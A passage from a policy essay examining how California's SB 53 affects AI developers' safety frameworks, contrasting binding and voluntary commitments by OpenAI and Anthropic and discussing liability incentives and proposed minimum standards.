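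These cases are stronger evidence that developers are separating enforceable promises from voluntary ones than that they are making fewer promises. OpenAI kept its stricter clause and acted on it three months later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but that commitment was in its voluntary policy, which SB 53's duty to comply didn't cover. Anthropic cited competition and the lack of government action, which explain the change better than liability does.

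Legal duties have also widened what some frameworks cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the document it wrote for regulators includes harmful manipulation, though only as an "exploratory" category. That document also sets out three tiers for loss of control, without which the Midas Project could not have made its September complaint.

A company can still be held legally liable for its strongest promises if it puts them in a voluntary document. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on general assurances about monitoring and secure testing. A cautious lawyer might therefore cut the assurances as well as the promises, which would leave campaigners with less to quote.

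Liability could also influence what a company concludes from its tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its strict thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. That pressure came from a voluntary rule, and a legal penalty for ignoring a threshold would add to it. An outsider would find a generous reading of a test result much harder to spot than a vague clause.

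Two companies are too few to settle the question. Researchers could compare how frameworks changed at developers just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, or score a company's binding and voluntary documents on the same criteria. They could start with SaferAI's framework ratings.

A minimum standard would reduce the incentive to be vague, because a company couldn't lower its legal risk by promising less than the minimum. Gallagher suggests copying financial reporting in the United States, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private bodies to work out the technical methods. California hasn't scheduled anything as ambitious. Under SB 53, its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update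 the definitions of who is covered, but it isn't required to recommend what a framework should contain.
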